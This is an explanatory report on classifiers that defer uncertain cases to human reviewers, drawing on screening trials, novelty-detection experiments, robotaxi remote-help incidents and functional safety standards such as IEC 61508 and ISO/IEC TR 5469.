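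| CoDoC, set to avoid false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The system also cut the number of human readings by 1.4 per woman, or about two thirds. The reduction in false positives is 25% according to the abstract, but about 20% when calculated from these specificities. The setting that finds more cancers also raises false alarms from 3.9% of healthy women to 4.9%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved on both the clinicians and the model for three of five commercial products.

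All these results come from old records. The radiologists had read an ordinary mix of mammograms without knowing a model had passed any of them on, so the study relies on the assumption that Jabbour and colleagues found to be wrong. The Dutch mammography study described at the start of this report has the same limitation. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that followed radiologists using AI in their daily work. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged more than half of the examinations as normal in the radiologist's worklist. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious, a safety-net alert marked the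 suspicious area and prompted a second look. The software left the remaining examinations unmarked. Two radiologists still read every examination, so PRAIM did not test deferral.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.7 for those working without it. Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per thousand with AI and 38.3 without. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Its alert appeared only after the radiologist had reached a decision, so it could not anchor the first reading. This timing is worth copying in other review systems.

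PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some of them read the examinations tagged normal with it and then switched to another program for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for it by giving the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be in either group. The result held up under many checks, but it depends on that correction. Some of the additional cancers detected were early ones that might never have caused harm.

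Eisemann and colleagues simulated automation by assuming that nobody read the examinations tagged normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower. They estimated that this would cut workload by 56.7%, the share of examinations tagged normal. But those examinations took an average of 39 seconds to read, compared with 67 seconds for the others, so reading time would fall by about 43%.

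Radiologists found cancer in at least 45 women tagged normal, or 1.7 per 10,000 with that tag. Any cancers that both readers missed would add to this. When at least one reader could see the tag, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these women, compared with 2.3 when neither could. Automation bias could explain the gap, but so could chance or the way radiologists chose their software. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of the women whose tag they could see, whereas automation bias would suggest fewer recalls.

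Systems that report only clearly normal chest X-rays work like the simulated version of PRAIM. They defer to a radiologist on every image they can't confidently call normal, so they can miss disease but can't raise a false alarm on their own. High sensitivity alone doesn't show that missed disease is rare among their "normal" reports. Suppose such a system wrongly clears 1% of abnormal X-rays and correctly clears 30% of normal ones. In a hospital where half of the X-rays are abnormal, about 3.2% of its "normal" reports would be wrong. In a screening programme where 5% are abnormal, the figure would be under 0.2%.

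*Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* tested a broader form of deferral, in which a model ruled pneumonia in or out when it was confident. The model decided more than half of the test cases, and a group of radiologists answering together decided the rest. The combination was more accurate than either the radiologists or the model alone. This test also used a fixed set of images and was not run in a working clinic.

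The strongest trial is MASAI, in Sweden, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. The software also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, so no woman got a result from the software alone. MASAI therefore tested triage and a change in the number of readers.

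*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives the earlier results: radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading. The final results count interval cancers, which screening missed and which were diagnosed between rounds or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The ratio of these rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.65 to 1.18, which is below the limit of 1.20 set in advance. AI-supported screening was therefore not much worse on this measure, but the trial doesn't prove that it was better. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5% compared with 73.8%, and specificity was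 98.5% in both groups.

This is good evidence for replacing the second reader on most mammograms, but only indirect evidence for removing the first, because the remaining radiologist may have caught the software's mistakes. Other studies changed the number of readers differently. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which the software was added to two radiologists as a third reader and could send an examination to their consensus meeting even if neither had flagged it.

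*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a British study of Google's software. Researchers tested it on 115,973 past mammograms, and a simulation in which it replaced the second reader cut reading time by 32%. They then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect anyone's care, and found that the inputs had shifted enough that the thresholds needed recalibrating. A clinic that plans its staffing from a retrospective study should first run the system silently like this and count how many cases it would defer.

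## Reading deferral rates as evidence about unknown inputs

A count of deferred cases helps a clinic plan its staffing, but it is weak evidence of safety, because a system that defers often may still fail to defer inputs it doesn't recognise. A stronger argument is that a system that deferred most of the unknown inputs in a test will handle unknown inputs safely in use.

### What the overall rate hides

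Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 500 are unknown. It defers 90% of the unknown inputs and 5% of the familiar ones. The last column shows what would happen if its novelty detector failed completely.

| | Inputs | Deferred, detector working | Deferred, detector missing every unknown input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 500 | 450 | 0 |
| Familiar | 99,500 | 4,975 | 4,975 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,425 (5.4%) | 4,975 (5.0%) |

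The two deferral rates differ by less than half a percentage point. If a slightly dirty lens raised the deferral rate for familiar inputs from 5.0% to 5.5%, the total rate would stay above 5.4% even with the detector broken.

The overall rate combines three quantities:

overall deferral rate = u × d + (1 − u) × f

An operator normally sees only the system's overall deferral rate, not separate rates for familiar and unknown inputs. When few inputs are unknown, nearly all deferrals are of familiar inputs, and the system could be deferring anywhere from 0 to 100% of the unknown ones.

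The reviewers can't easily tell either. Only 8% of the cases they receive are unknown inputs (450 of 5,425), so they should expect to see mostly ordinary cases even when the detector works well.

### Simulating unknown inputs

Khokhar and colleagues included unknown inputs in their experiments on fail-controlled classifiers, which supplied the intrusion figures used earlier. They used tabular data from three sources, and in each the classifier had to tell normal operation from attacks or faults.

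The unknown inputs were kinds of attack or fault that were withheld from training and appeared only in the test. For network intrusions, these were two password-guessing attacks and one type of infiltration, which together made up 20% of the test data. For a compressor on a metro train, they were oil leaks (12%), and for a set of software errors, they were the errors from three services (8%). Adding random noise to the tables was rejected as a method, because a noisy row might still be ordinary or might belong to a different class.

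The researchers altered some photographs of faces, flowers and food by rotating them 90 degrees, changing their colours, adding noise or using a generative network. They gave others small changes calculated to increase the classifier's error, a standard form of attack. Altered images made up 20% of each image test.

The table gives the results on the three tabular datasets for a random forest with an input checker, a separate classifier that flags inputs as unfamiliar.

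| | Intrusions | Compressor | Software errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown inputs in the test | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Error rate before deferral | 12.3% | 12.6% | 6.2% |
| Deferral rate | 22.2% | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Residual error rate | 2.6% | Under 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Deferred cases that were errors | 44% | Nearly 100% | 66% |
| Unknown inputs deferred | 83% | 100% | 82% |

Adding an output check to the intrusion system gave the figures in the table of four outcomes near the start of this report.

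The compressor result is close to ideal, since the system deferred nearly all the errors and almost nothing else. The figures also imply that the classifier got nearly every oil leak wrong. The unknown inputs, the errors and the deferred cases were almost the same set, so a checker could find nearly all the errors just by recognising oil leaks.

On the intrusion data, these sets overlapped much less. The system deferred 22.2% of the traffic, of which about 16.6 percentage points were unknown attacks and the other 5.6 were familiar traffic. The classifier would have been right on 12.4 points of what was deferred. Even if that included all the familiar traffic, the remaining 6.8 points must have been unknown attacks, so the classifier would have been right on at least two in five of the unknown attacks deferred. This is possible because it only had to label traffic "attack" or "normal", and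 an unfamiliar attack can still look like an attack.

The test also contained far more unknown inputs than most systems would encounter. About 75% of the deferred intrusion cases were unknown. If only 0.5% of inputs were unknown, the same detector's overall deferral rate would fall to about 7.4%, and fewer than 6% of the deferred cases would be unknown.

### Equal rates with different results

In the 2024 conference version of the study, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues used the same classifier to compare two ways of deferring on the compressor data. Without deferral, the classifier was wrong on 12.6% of inputs.

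| Check | Deferral rate | Residual error rate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checker | 12.5% | 0.13% | 99% |
| Threshold on the classifier's confidence | 12.8% | 11.4% | 9% |

The deferral rates alone give no reason to prefer either system. Deferring 12.8% of the inputs at random would have removed about 12.8% of the errors, slightly more than the confidence threshold removed.

The researchers also largely chose the deferral rate at that threshold. They set the threshold at the 15th percentile of the confidence scores on separate data, so that every classifier would defer roughly 15% of its inputs. On the test data, which included the unknown inputs, the tabular classifiers deferred between 3.8% and 21.0%. The lowest rate came from a random forest on the compressor data. Oil leaks, which were absent from its training data, made up 12% of those inputs, so it must have classified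 at least two thirds of the leaks without deferring.

A system that defers often can still make many errors on the cases it decides. On one set of photographs, the classifier was wrong 40.8% of the time. The most cautious arrangement deferred 52% of the images and misclassified 13.9% of all images, so it was wrong on 29% of those it decided.

The decision tree described earlier is at the other extreme, since it always outputs full confidence. With an output checker, it deferred no inputs from the three tabular datasets, although it was wrong on 6% to 13% of inputs. An operator could easily read its zero deferral rate as a sign that all the inputs were familiar.

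Even the share of unknown inputs deferred doesn't determine how many errors remain. In the 2025 experiments, the input checker deferred the same oil leaks whichever classifier it was protecting, but the residual error rate was under 0.1% with the random forest, 2.5% with logistic regression and 5.1% with naive Bayes. Logistic regression and naive Bayes also made mistakes on familiar inputs, which a novelty check isn't designed to catch.

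### The share of unknown inputs deferred, by architecture

Khokhar and colleagues also tested each arrangement on unknown inputs alone. The table shows the percentage deferred.

| Arrangement | Intrusions | Software errors | Compressor | Faces | Flowers | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input checker | 83 | 82 | 100 | 99 | 83 | 86 |
| Output checker | 0 | 4 | 0 | 90 | 32 | 26 |
| Wrapper with both checks | 78 | 50 | 98 | 100 | 87 | 89 |
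| Fallback chain | 73 | 48 | 98 | 82 | 19 | 12 |
| Fallback chain with a last member that rarely or never defers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 | 17 | 11 |
| Voting | 83 | 82 | 100 | 90 | 37 | 25 |
| Weighted voting | 78 | 49 | 98 | 100 | 80 | 86 |
| Stacking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 22 | 20 |

The output checker deferred almost none of the unknown attacks and faults. On images, the share it deferred ranged from 26% to 90%, so a builder who had tested it only on faces would have greatly overestimated it.

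Some of the differences come from the parts the researchers used, not from how they arranged them. On the tabular data, the wrapper seems to catch fewer unknown inputs than an input checker alone, but the wrapper contained a different and mostly weaker input checker. With the same checker, it would catch at least as many, because it defers whenever either of its checks fails.

Two systems can both defer none of the unknown inputs and still differ greatly in safety. On the compressor data, where the oil leaks were the unknown inputs, stacking deferred none of them and still achieved nearly perfect accuracy, because it treats the other classifiers' deferrals as signs of a fault. The fallback chain whose last member never defers also deferred none of them, but it was only about as accurate as an ordinary random forest, which got one input in eight wrong.

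The input checker's image results are hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The checker deferred an average of 89% of the altered images in this test. If a fifth of the images in the main test were altered, it should have deferred at least 18% of all images there, but the reported average is 3.2%. The test on unknown inputs may have used different images or stronger alterations. Without an explanation, the high figures for the checker, and for the arrangements that depend on it, are weak evidence.

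### What a simulated unknown can't show

Neither version of the study specifies which examples of unknown inputs were used to train the input checkers. The conference version describes the checker as a classifier that sorts inputs into known and unknown, and such a classifier normally needs examples of both. If those examples included the withheld attacks, the 83% measures how well the checker recognises attacks it was trained on. If they came from somewhere else, the result is much more impressive, because the attacks were new to the checker.

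A deeper problem is that researchers choose the "unknown" test inputs from those they already know about. An attack withheld from training is new to the classifier, but someone has already recorded and labelled it, using the same instruments as for the training data. An attack that nobody has thought of may not show up in those measurements at all. Rotated photographs are also convenient test inputs, since anyone can produce them with one line of code, but they may have little in common with the unfamiliar inputs the system eventually receives.

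Builders with access to the real equipment can do better. Khokhar and colleagues suggest collecting images in particular weather, running hardware at untested temperatures and humidity levels, and carrying out new attacks. It would also help if a separate team chose the unknown inputs and kept them from the developers until the final test, because inputs that a developer has used to pick the best of several detectors have become part of the design data.

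Small tests add statistical uncertainty. If a system defers 45 of 50 unknown inputs, the observed rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 97%. The system might therefore fail to defer between 17 and 109 of the 500 unknown inputs in the opening example. Narrowing the interval to about 3 percentage points either way would require testing about 385 unknown inputs.

Testing more inputs of the same kind doesn't show how the system handles kinds that the test left out. The 100% result for the compressor may rest on many measurements, but they all come from one kind of fault. Suppose a test covers five kinds of novelty, picked at random from all those that could occur, and the system catches every one. At 95% confidence, it could still miss as many as 45% of all kinds. Real tests support even weaker conclusions, because nobody can sample at random from kinds of novelty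 that include some nobody has imagined.

### Driverless cars and requests for help

Self-driving cars are the best-known learned systems that the public has tried to judge by how often they hand over to a person. California's testing rules led companies to report disengagements, in which a car leaves automated mode because of a failure or because the test driver has to take over for safety. Newspapers can then rank companies by miles driven per disengagement.

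Companies and researchers have long disputed what miles per disengagement means. A car on quiet suburban roads will have fewer disengagements than the same car in a city centre, and companies have to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. The figure also combines cases where the car hands over control with cases where the driver has to take it. Suppose two cars each drive 100,000 miles with ten disengagements. The first detects the problem and hands over all ten times, while the second detects nothing and its driver grabs the wheel each time. Both average 10,000 miles per disengagement, but the second car failed to defer all ten times.

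The nearest equivalent to a deferral in a driverless taxi is a request to a remote helper. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often their cars make such requests. All seven refused to say, according to a report by his office. Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often Their “Self‑Driving” Cars Actually Need Humans* adds that the companies called the number confidential business information, and that Waymo said improvements had "materially reduced" its requests.

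Fewer requests for help could mean that the cars understand more situations, or that they fail more often to ask when they should. Publishing the request rate would not show which explanation is right. An incident in Austin, Texas, shows why the answers humans give to these requests also matter.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a school bus that stopped to pick up children on the morning of January 12, 2026, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote helper in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed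 the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

The helper's wrong answer clearly contributed to the incident, although the board has not yet determined the probable cause. The car had correctly stopped and asked the right question, so this would count as a success in a table of deferral rates. But the car would have been safer if it had waited for the stop arms to fold in without asking anyone.

School buses are also familiar inputs for a driverless taxi in an American city. The car's question suggests that it recognised the bus but not the state of its signals, which would make the input ambiguous rather than unknown. If a remote helper can answer such a question wrongly, a high rate of requests about stranger scenes offers little reassurance on its own.

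The wider record suggests that remote help was only part of the problem. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cites 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by November 2025. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo blamed a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. The company updated the software on November 17 and said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. The school district reported five more incidents that month after the update.

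In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the software fix, according to its filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and the query is not a finding that the fix failed. The counts don't separate incidents in which the car requested help from those in which it drove on by itself. Without that split, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the company should work on its detectors, its driving software or its helpers.

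Stopping can also be dangerous. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Waymo's taxis froze and blocked other cars when a power failure put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025. A car that stops because it can't interpret a junction has arguably detected the limits of its competence. But a whole fleet stopping at once can obstruct a city, and a deferral rate would not show whether the cars had stopped somewhere safe.

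### When the rate becomes a target

If a regulator or manager sets a target for the deferral rate, the builder has a reason to meet it in whatever way is easiest.

If the target is a minimum, the builder can meet it by deferring more inputs at random. In the opening example, randomly deferring 5% of the inputs the system now decides would create about 4,700 extra reviews and catch two or three of the 50 missed unknown inputs. The deferral rate would rise from 5.4% to more than 10%, making the system look almost twice as cautious.

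A maximum deferral rate is more dangerous, because the easiest way to meet it is to raise the novelty threshold above which the system defers. Suppose the novelty scores of familiar and unknown inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold to cut deferrals of familiar inputs from 5% to 1% would also lower the share of unknown inputs caught from 90% to about 73%. The overall deferral rate would fall from 5.4% to 1.4%, which would look like an improvement, but the number of unknown inputs missed would rise from 50 to about 137 out of 500.

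A company can lower its deferral rate without changing the system. It can operate only where the inputs are easy, tell test drivers to wait longer before taking over, or stop counting some requests for help. Waiting longer to take over a car could cause the accident that the test driver is there to prevent.

A target for the share of unknown inputs deferred is better, but the builder can still choose inputs that are easy to recognize as unknown. Adding many handwritten digits to a test of photographs, for example, will make the share very high. A system that defers everything scores 100%, so the share means little without the deferral rate on familiar inputs from the same test.

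### What a deferral rate can contribute

The strongest argument for monitoring the overall deferral rate is that an operator can measure it continuously and without labels, unlike the residual error rate. A sudden change is a good reason to look for a cause, though a steady rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

The overall deferral rate also limits how many unknown inputs a builder can claim the system deferred, since that number can't exceed the total deferred. On the intrusion data, the random forest with an output checker deferred 0.1% of inputs when 20% were unknown, so it can't have deferred more than about 0.5% of the unknown ones. That was enough to reject it as a novelty detector. The same arithmetic revealed the conflict in the image results.

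Separate deferral rates for unknown and familiar inputs are much more informative than the overall rate. In the opening example, the system is 18 times as likely to defer an unknown input as a familiar one. The chance that an input is unknown rises from 0.5% to 8.3% if the system defers it, and falls to about 0.05% if the system decides it. This improves safety, even though most deferred inputs are familiar.

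To judge whether a system handles unknown inputs safely, an assessor would need at least these figures:

- The deferral rate for each type of unknown input, with the number of cases tested. An average of 90% could mean that the system catches nine types every time and the tenth never.
- The residual error rate, separately for familiar inputs and for each type of unknown input. Some of the unknown inputs that slip through will do no harm, because the classifier gets them right.
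- The share of inputs that the system defers although the classifier would have been right, since these take up the reviewers' time.
- What happened after each deferral: whether the reviewer was right, how long the answer took, and what the system did while it waited.

Companies rarely publish their reviewers' error rate on deferred inputs, but it can matter most. Suppose the classifier in the opening example would be wrong on 60% of unknown inputs, and the reviewers are wrong on 20% of those they receive. Without deferral, the 500 unknown inputs would lead to 300 errors. With deferral, the 50 missed inputs would lead to 30 errors and the 450 deferred ones to 90, for a total of 120. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 95% would cut the total to 110, while halving the reviewers' error rate would cut it to 75.

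## What functional safety standards ask of a classifier that defers

If a system's wrong decision could injure someone, its builder may have to convince an outside assessor that the system is safe. In industry and transport, assessors use functional safety standards, which engineers developed for relays, controllers and hand-written software. The rules for trained models are still incomplete.

### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

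Suppose a camera watches the area around a factory robot, and a classifier decides whether anyone is within reach of the arm. The arm stops if the answer is yes and keeps moving if it is no. If the classifier's confidence is too low, it defers to a worker at a screen.

The moving arm is a hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The hazardous event is the arm hitting someone, and the safe state is a stopped arm. A safety function brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to a specific hazardous event. Here, it stops the arm when someone comes within reach. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on such functions working correctly. A loan classifier falls outside it, since a wrong refusal doesn't physically harm anyone.

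The basic functional safety standard is IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Many industries use it directly or through their own standards based on it. IEC 61508 separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks, for example when a relay's contacts weld together, and engineers can estimate its rate from records of similar parts. A systematic failure has a fixed cause, such as a programming error, and recurs whenever the same conditions do. Engineers can remove it only by changing the design, the manufacturing process or the way people operate the equipment.

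A classifier's mistakes are systematic, because the same image normally gets the same wrong answer every time. They look random only because nobody knows when such an image will come. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (iTeh Standards, 2025), the draft third edition of the standard, states that the probability of systematic failures can't in general be quantified. Developers may still claim to have met a failure limit if they fulfil all the requirements, including those for avoiding and controlling systematic faults. A classifier's error rate can be measured on test data, but engineers have not yet agreed on a set of development methods that would justify the same claim.

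The failure limits come in four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers choose a level for each safety function according to how much it must reduce the risk.

| SIL | Chance of a dangerous failure per demand, for functions needed at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
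| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Only dangerous failures count toward the failure limits in functional safety standards. The classifier fails dangerously when it misses a person. If it reports a person who isn't there, the arm stops, which interrupts production but hurts nobody. Deferral prevents some dangerous failures, but only if the arm stops while it waits for the worker's answer.

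The limits are very strict by the standards of machine learning. The classifier described earlier, with a 0.1% error rate, makes 3.6 errors an hour, which is 360,000 times the loosest hourly limit for SIL 1. Most of those errors would be harmless, because usually nobody is near the arm, but a gap that large is hard to close by improving the classifier alone. People don't easily meet the limits either. A reviewer who has to step in only once a year but misses the danger 15% of the time does not meet SIL 1.

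### Why trained models fit the rules badly

In a conventional design, the robot might have a light curtain, a row of beams across the entrance to its work area. The specification requires the arm to stop within 0.3 seconds after something interrupts a beam. An engineer can identify the circuit or the lines of code that stop the arm and test whether they meet this requirement.

No such specification exists for "recognise a person". According to ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, a technical report on functional safety and AI, the choice of training data largely takes the place of the specification in machine learning. This leaves no individual requirements to trace through the design, and "What is not in the data cannot be learned." An identical text is available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

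Safety measures for a learned classifier are also hard to separate from one another. Engineers normally give each risk its own countermeasure and test each countermeasure separately. If the robot's classifier misses kneeling people, its developers can add pictures of them to the training data, but the retrained network may then do worse on people in dark overalls. The developers therefore have to repeat all the earlier tests after every fix.

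Ordinary software tests work partly because the structure of the code resembles the structure of the problem. A program with separate branches for day and night needs tests of both. A neural network has no separate branch for night, so a tester who runs every part of it learns little about which situations the tests have covered.

TR 5469 notes that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still current, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That advice covers only fault correction and was not meant as a rule for image classifiers.

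### Classes of technology and levels of use

TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to how well existing methods can deal with it:

- Class I covers technology that developers can build and review under existing standards, such as a simple linear formula whose numbers an engineer has checked.
- Class II covers technology for which existing standards are not enough, but where extra methods of design and testing can fill the gap.
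- Class III covers technology for which no known set of methods is enough.

One system can contain parts from different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network may be in Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in Class II or III. The choice between Class II and Class III depends on whether the builder can find convincing extra methods, so two assessors could classify the same network differently.

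A separate scale describes how a system uses the technology. The robot examples are invented.

| Level | Role of the AI | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and able to make automated decisions | The classifier decides whether the arm stops |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but unable to make automated decisions | A model reports that the lens is getting dirty |
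| B1 | A development tool, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model helps to design the stopping rule |
| B2 | A development tool, with no automated decisions | A model suggests situations to test |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | The classifier slows the arm early, and the light curtain does the stopping |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A separate computer counts finished parts |

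For Class II, the builder needs a suitable set of extra requirements at every level except D. Class III can be used only at level D.

Deferral by itself doesn't move a classifier to a lower level. One that defers 90% of its images is still at A1 if it can let the arm keep moving on the other 10%. A designer can get to level C by giving the safety function to a conventional device, such as the light curtain. The classifier can still make accidents rarer, because the curtain has to act less often, but nobody has to prove that the classifier never misses a person. Where such a device exists, this is probably the easiest way to get a system with a neural network approved. It doesn't help with tasks like recognising a pedestrian from a moving car, because no simple device is good enough at them.

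The scheme also allows levels A to C only for models that finish learning before use. This rules out online learning to defer, which keeps adjusting its choice of reviewer from case to case. Changing the rule during use may improve its average performance, but the assessor will not have examined the changed rule.

### The three-stage principle

For technology in Class II, TR 5469 divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, turning data and human knowledge into a model, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. At each stage, developers name the properties they want, find methods that could deliver them, and derive acceptance criteria from those methods. They then have to make an overall argument that connects the criteria to a general principle for tolerable risk, such as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable".

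For the robot, a property of the data might be that it includes people in every posture and lighting condition that the hazard analysis identifies. A property of the model might be that small changes to an image don't change the answer, and a property of the outputs might be that the confidence score is low whenever the classifier is likely to be wrong. The deferral threshold can be one of the criteria for these properties, since they can include limits on estimated uncertainty. The threshold is then one piece of evidence among many and needs its own justification.

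The technical report also says there should be enough test data to cover every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis and all reasonable variations of it, and that the results should be stable when the inputs vary slightly. This approach is good for known hazards. For unknown inputs, it has the same weakness as the simulated unknown inputs described earlier, because people can list only scenarios they have thought of.

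### Monitors that switch to a back-up

Clause 10.2 of TR 5469 comes closest to describing a system that defers. It starts from the premise that an architecture that tolerates failures is better than one that relies only on improving the AI. One option is to have several models vote. Another is to keep the AI's outputs within fixed limits, although if the limits are too tight, the AI can only reproduce them. The third is a runtime monitor that checks the AI's inputs, outputs or internal state and switches to a back-up when it detects a possible problem. The back-up can be a simpler controller or just a power cut.

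Four points guide the design of a monitor:

- which faults of the AI it is meant to detect
- how those faults show themselves while the system is running
- how different monitors compare in tests
- what the system does after a detection, both to get around the fault and to avert the hazard it may have caused

The last point is easy to neglect, but a machine can't always reach its safe state in time. Suppose the robot needs half a second to detect a problem and stop, and people approach it at 1.6 metres per second. A person can cover 0.8 metres before the arm stops, so the monitor has to act while they are at least that far out of reach. If the system first waits ten seconds for the worker at the screen to answer, the person could walk 16 metres. The system therefore has to stop the arm at once and leave the worker to decide only when it may restart.

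The clause includes a warning that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong answers with high confidence, both on inputs unlike the training data and after tiny changes to ordinary inputs. A monitor that checks only the confidence score therefore has the same weakness as the output checkers described earlier.

The clause mentions human reviewers briefly when it discusses uncertainty wrappers, which are components around a model that estimate how much to trust its current answer. The system can use the estimate automatically, or people can use it to judge whether the answer is valid. The technical report doesn't specify how sure the model has to be, how many cases people should see, or how accurate those people have to be. Elsewhere, it warns that a human supervisor sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can even add to it. For example, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice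 on the road might wonder why the automated car is going so slowly and take over.

A monitor may itself use AI, in which case its independence from the main model becomes part of the justification. The wording stops short of a requirement, but the reasoning is sound, because a monitor trained on the same pictures as the classifier may well miss the same people. The technical report lists ways to make redundant models differ, including separate teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors, though none of these guarantees independence.

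Testing company Nemko Digital's explainer, *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, notes that a technical report contains guidance, not mandatory requirements. A supplier who advertises a classifier as "compliant with TR 5469" is therefore claiming very little.

### The rules still in preparation

The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements. A joint working group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project page, describes the first of its three parts as requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and part 3 gives examples. ISS's *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, a Serbian listing, shows that the comment period for the committee draft of part 3 closed on April 11, 2026. A committee draft is an early version, so its contents can still change.

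The third edition of IEC 61508 is further along. The final vote on part 1 closes on November 13, 2026, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains in force. The new edition mentions AI in its scope for the first time, and Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists a separate annex in the software part with guidance on data-driven systems.

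The 2025 draft applies to Class I software, and to Class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It excludes Class III software, although the hardware that runs it can have a SIL. If the final text keeps this arrangement, the new edition won't be enough on its own for most trained classifiers, because it relies on TS 22440 for the additional requirements. A builder who needs approval in the meantime has to agree with the assessor on what evidence will count, which makes the result harder to predict and to compare with other approvals.

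### Cars, aircraft and trains

The sector documents differ mainly in what should happen once a system can't decide.

| Setting | Main documents | Usual fallback | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a driver | ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 | The driver takes over | The driver needs time to notice and react |
| Driverless car | The same, and UL 4600 | The car stops somewhere safe | Stopping can block traffic or cause a crash |
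| Aircraft | Guidance from the EU Aviation Safety Agency | The crew or a conventional system flies on | Stopping is impossible |
| Train | European railway standards such as EN 50128 and EN 50129 | The train stops | Some places are dangerous to stop in |

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how three of the documents fit together for cars. ISO 26262 covers random and systematic faults. ISO 21448 covers cases where nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing a low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds requirements for AI and is designed for use with the other two.

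Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard partly by how easily the driver or other people could avoid the harm, and an easily controlled hazard gets less strict requirements. That reasoning fails if the driver has stopped paying attention. A car at 108 km/h travels 300 metres in ten seconds, so a system that defers to its driver must be able to drive safely until the driver is ready to take over.

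ISO 21448 deals most directly with unknown inputs. It divides driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios safe enough and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. They set and defend their own acceptance criteria. Patel and Jung's tests of car detectors in rain, described earlier, were meant to support this kind of analysis.

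Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the safety requirements for an AI system from several sources, including a definition of its input space and weaknesses found in operation. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) works through the example of a module that detects whether an automated car is still inside its approved area.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) makes a more ambitious argument, that its monitor, FAME, can serve as a safety mechanism under ISO 26262. If the complex AI failed silently, the monitor would detect the failure and trigger the safe state. The paper calls this a clear and defensible path to certification. This approach does reduce the problem to a smaller component that is easier to check. But the argument depends on evidence that the monitor catches the AI's failures, including those on unforeseen inputs, and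 that evidence is hard to produce.

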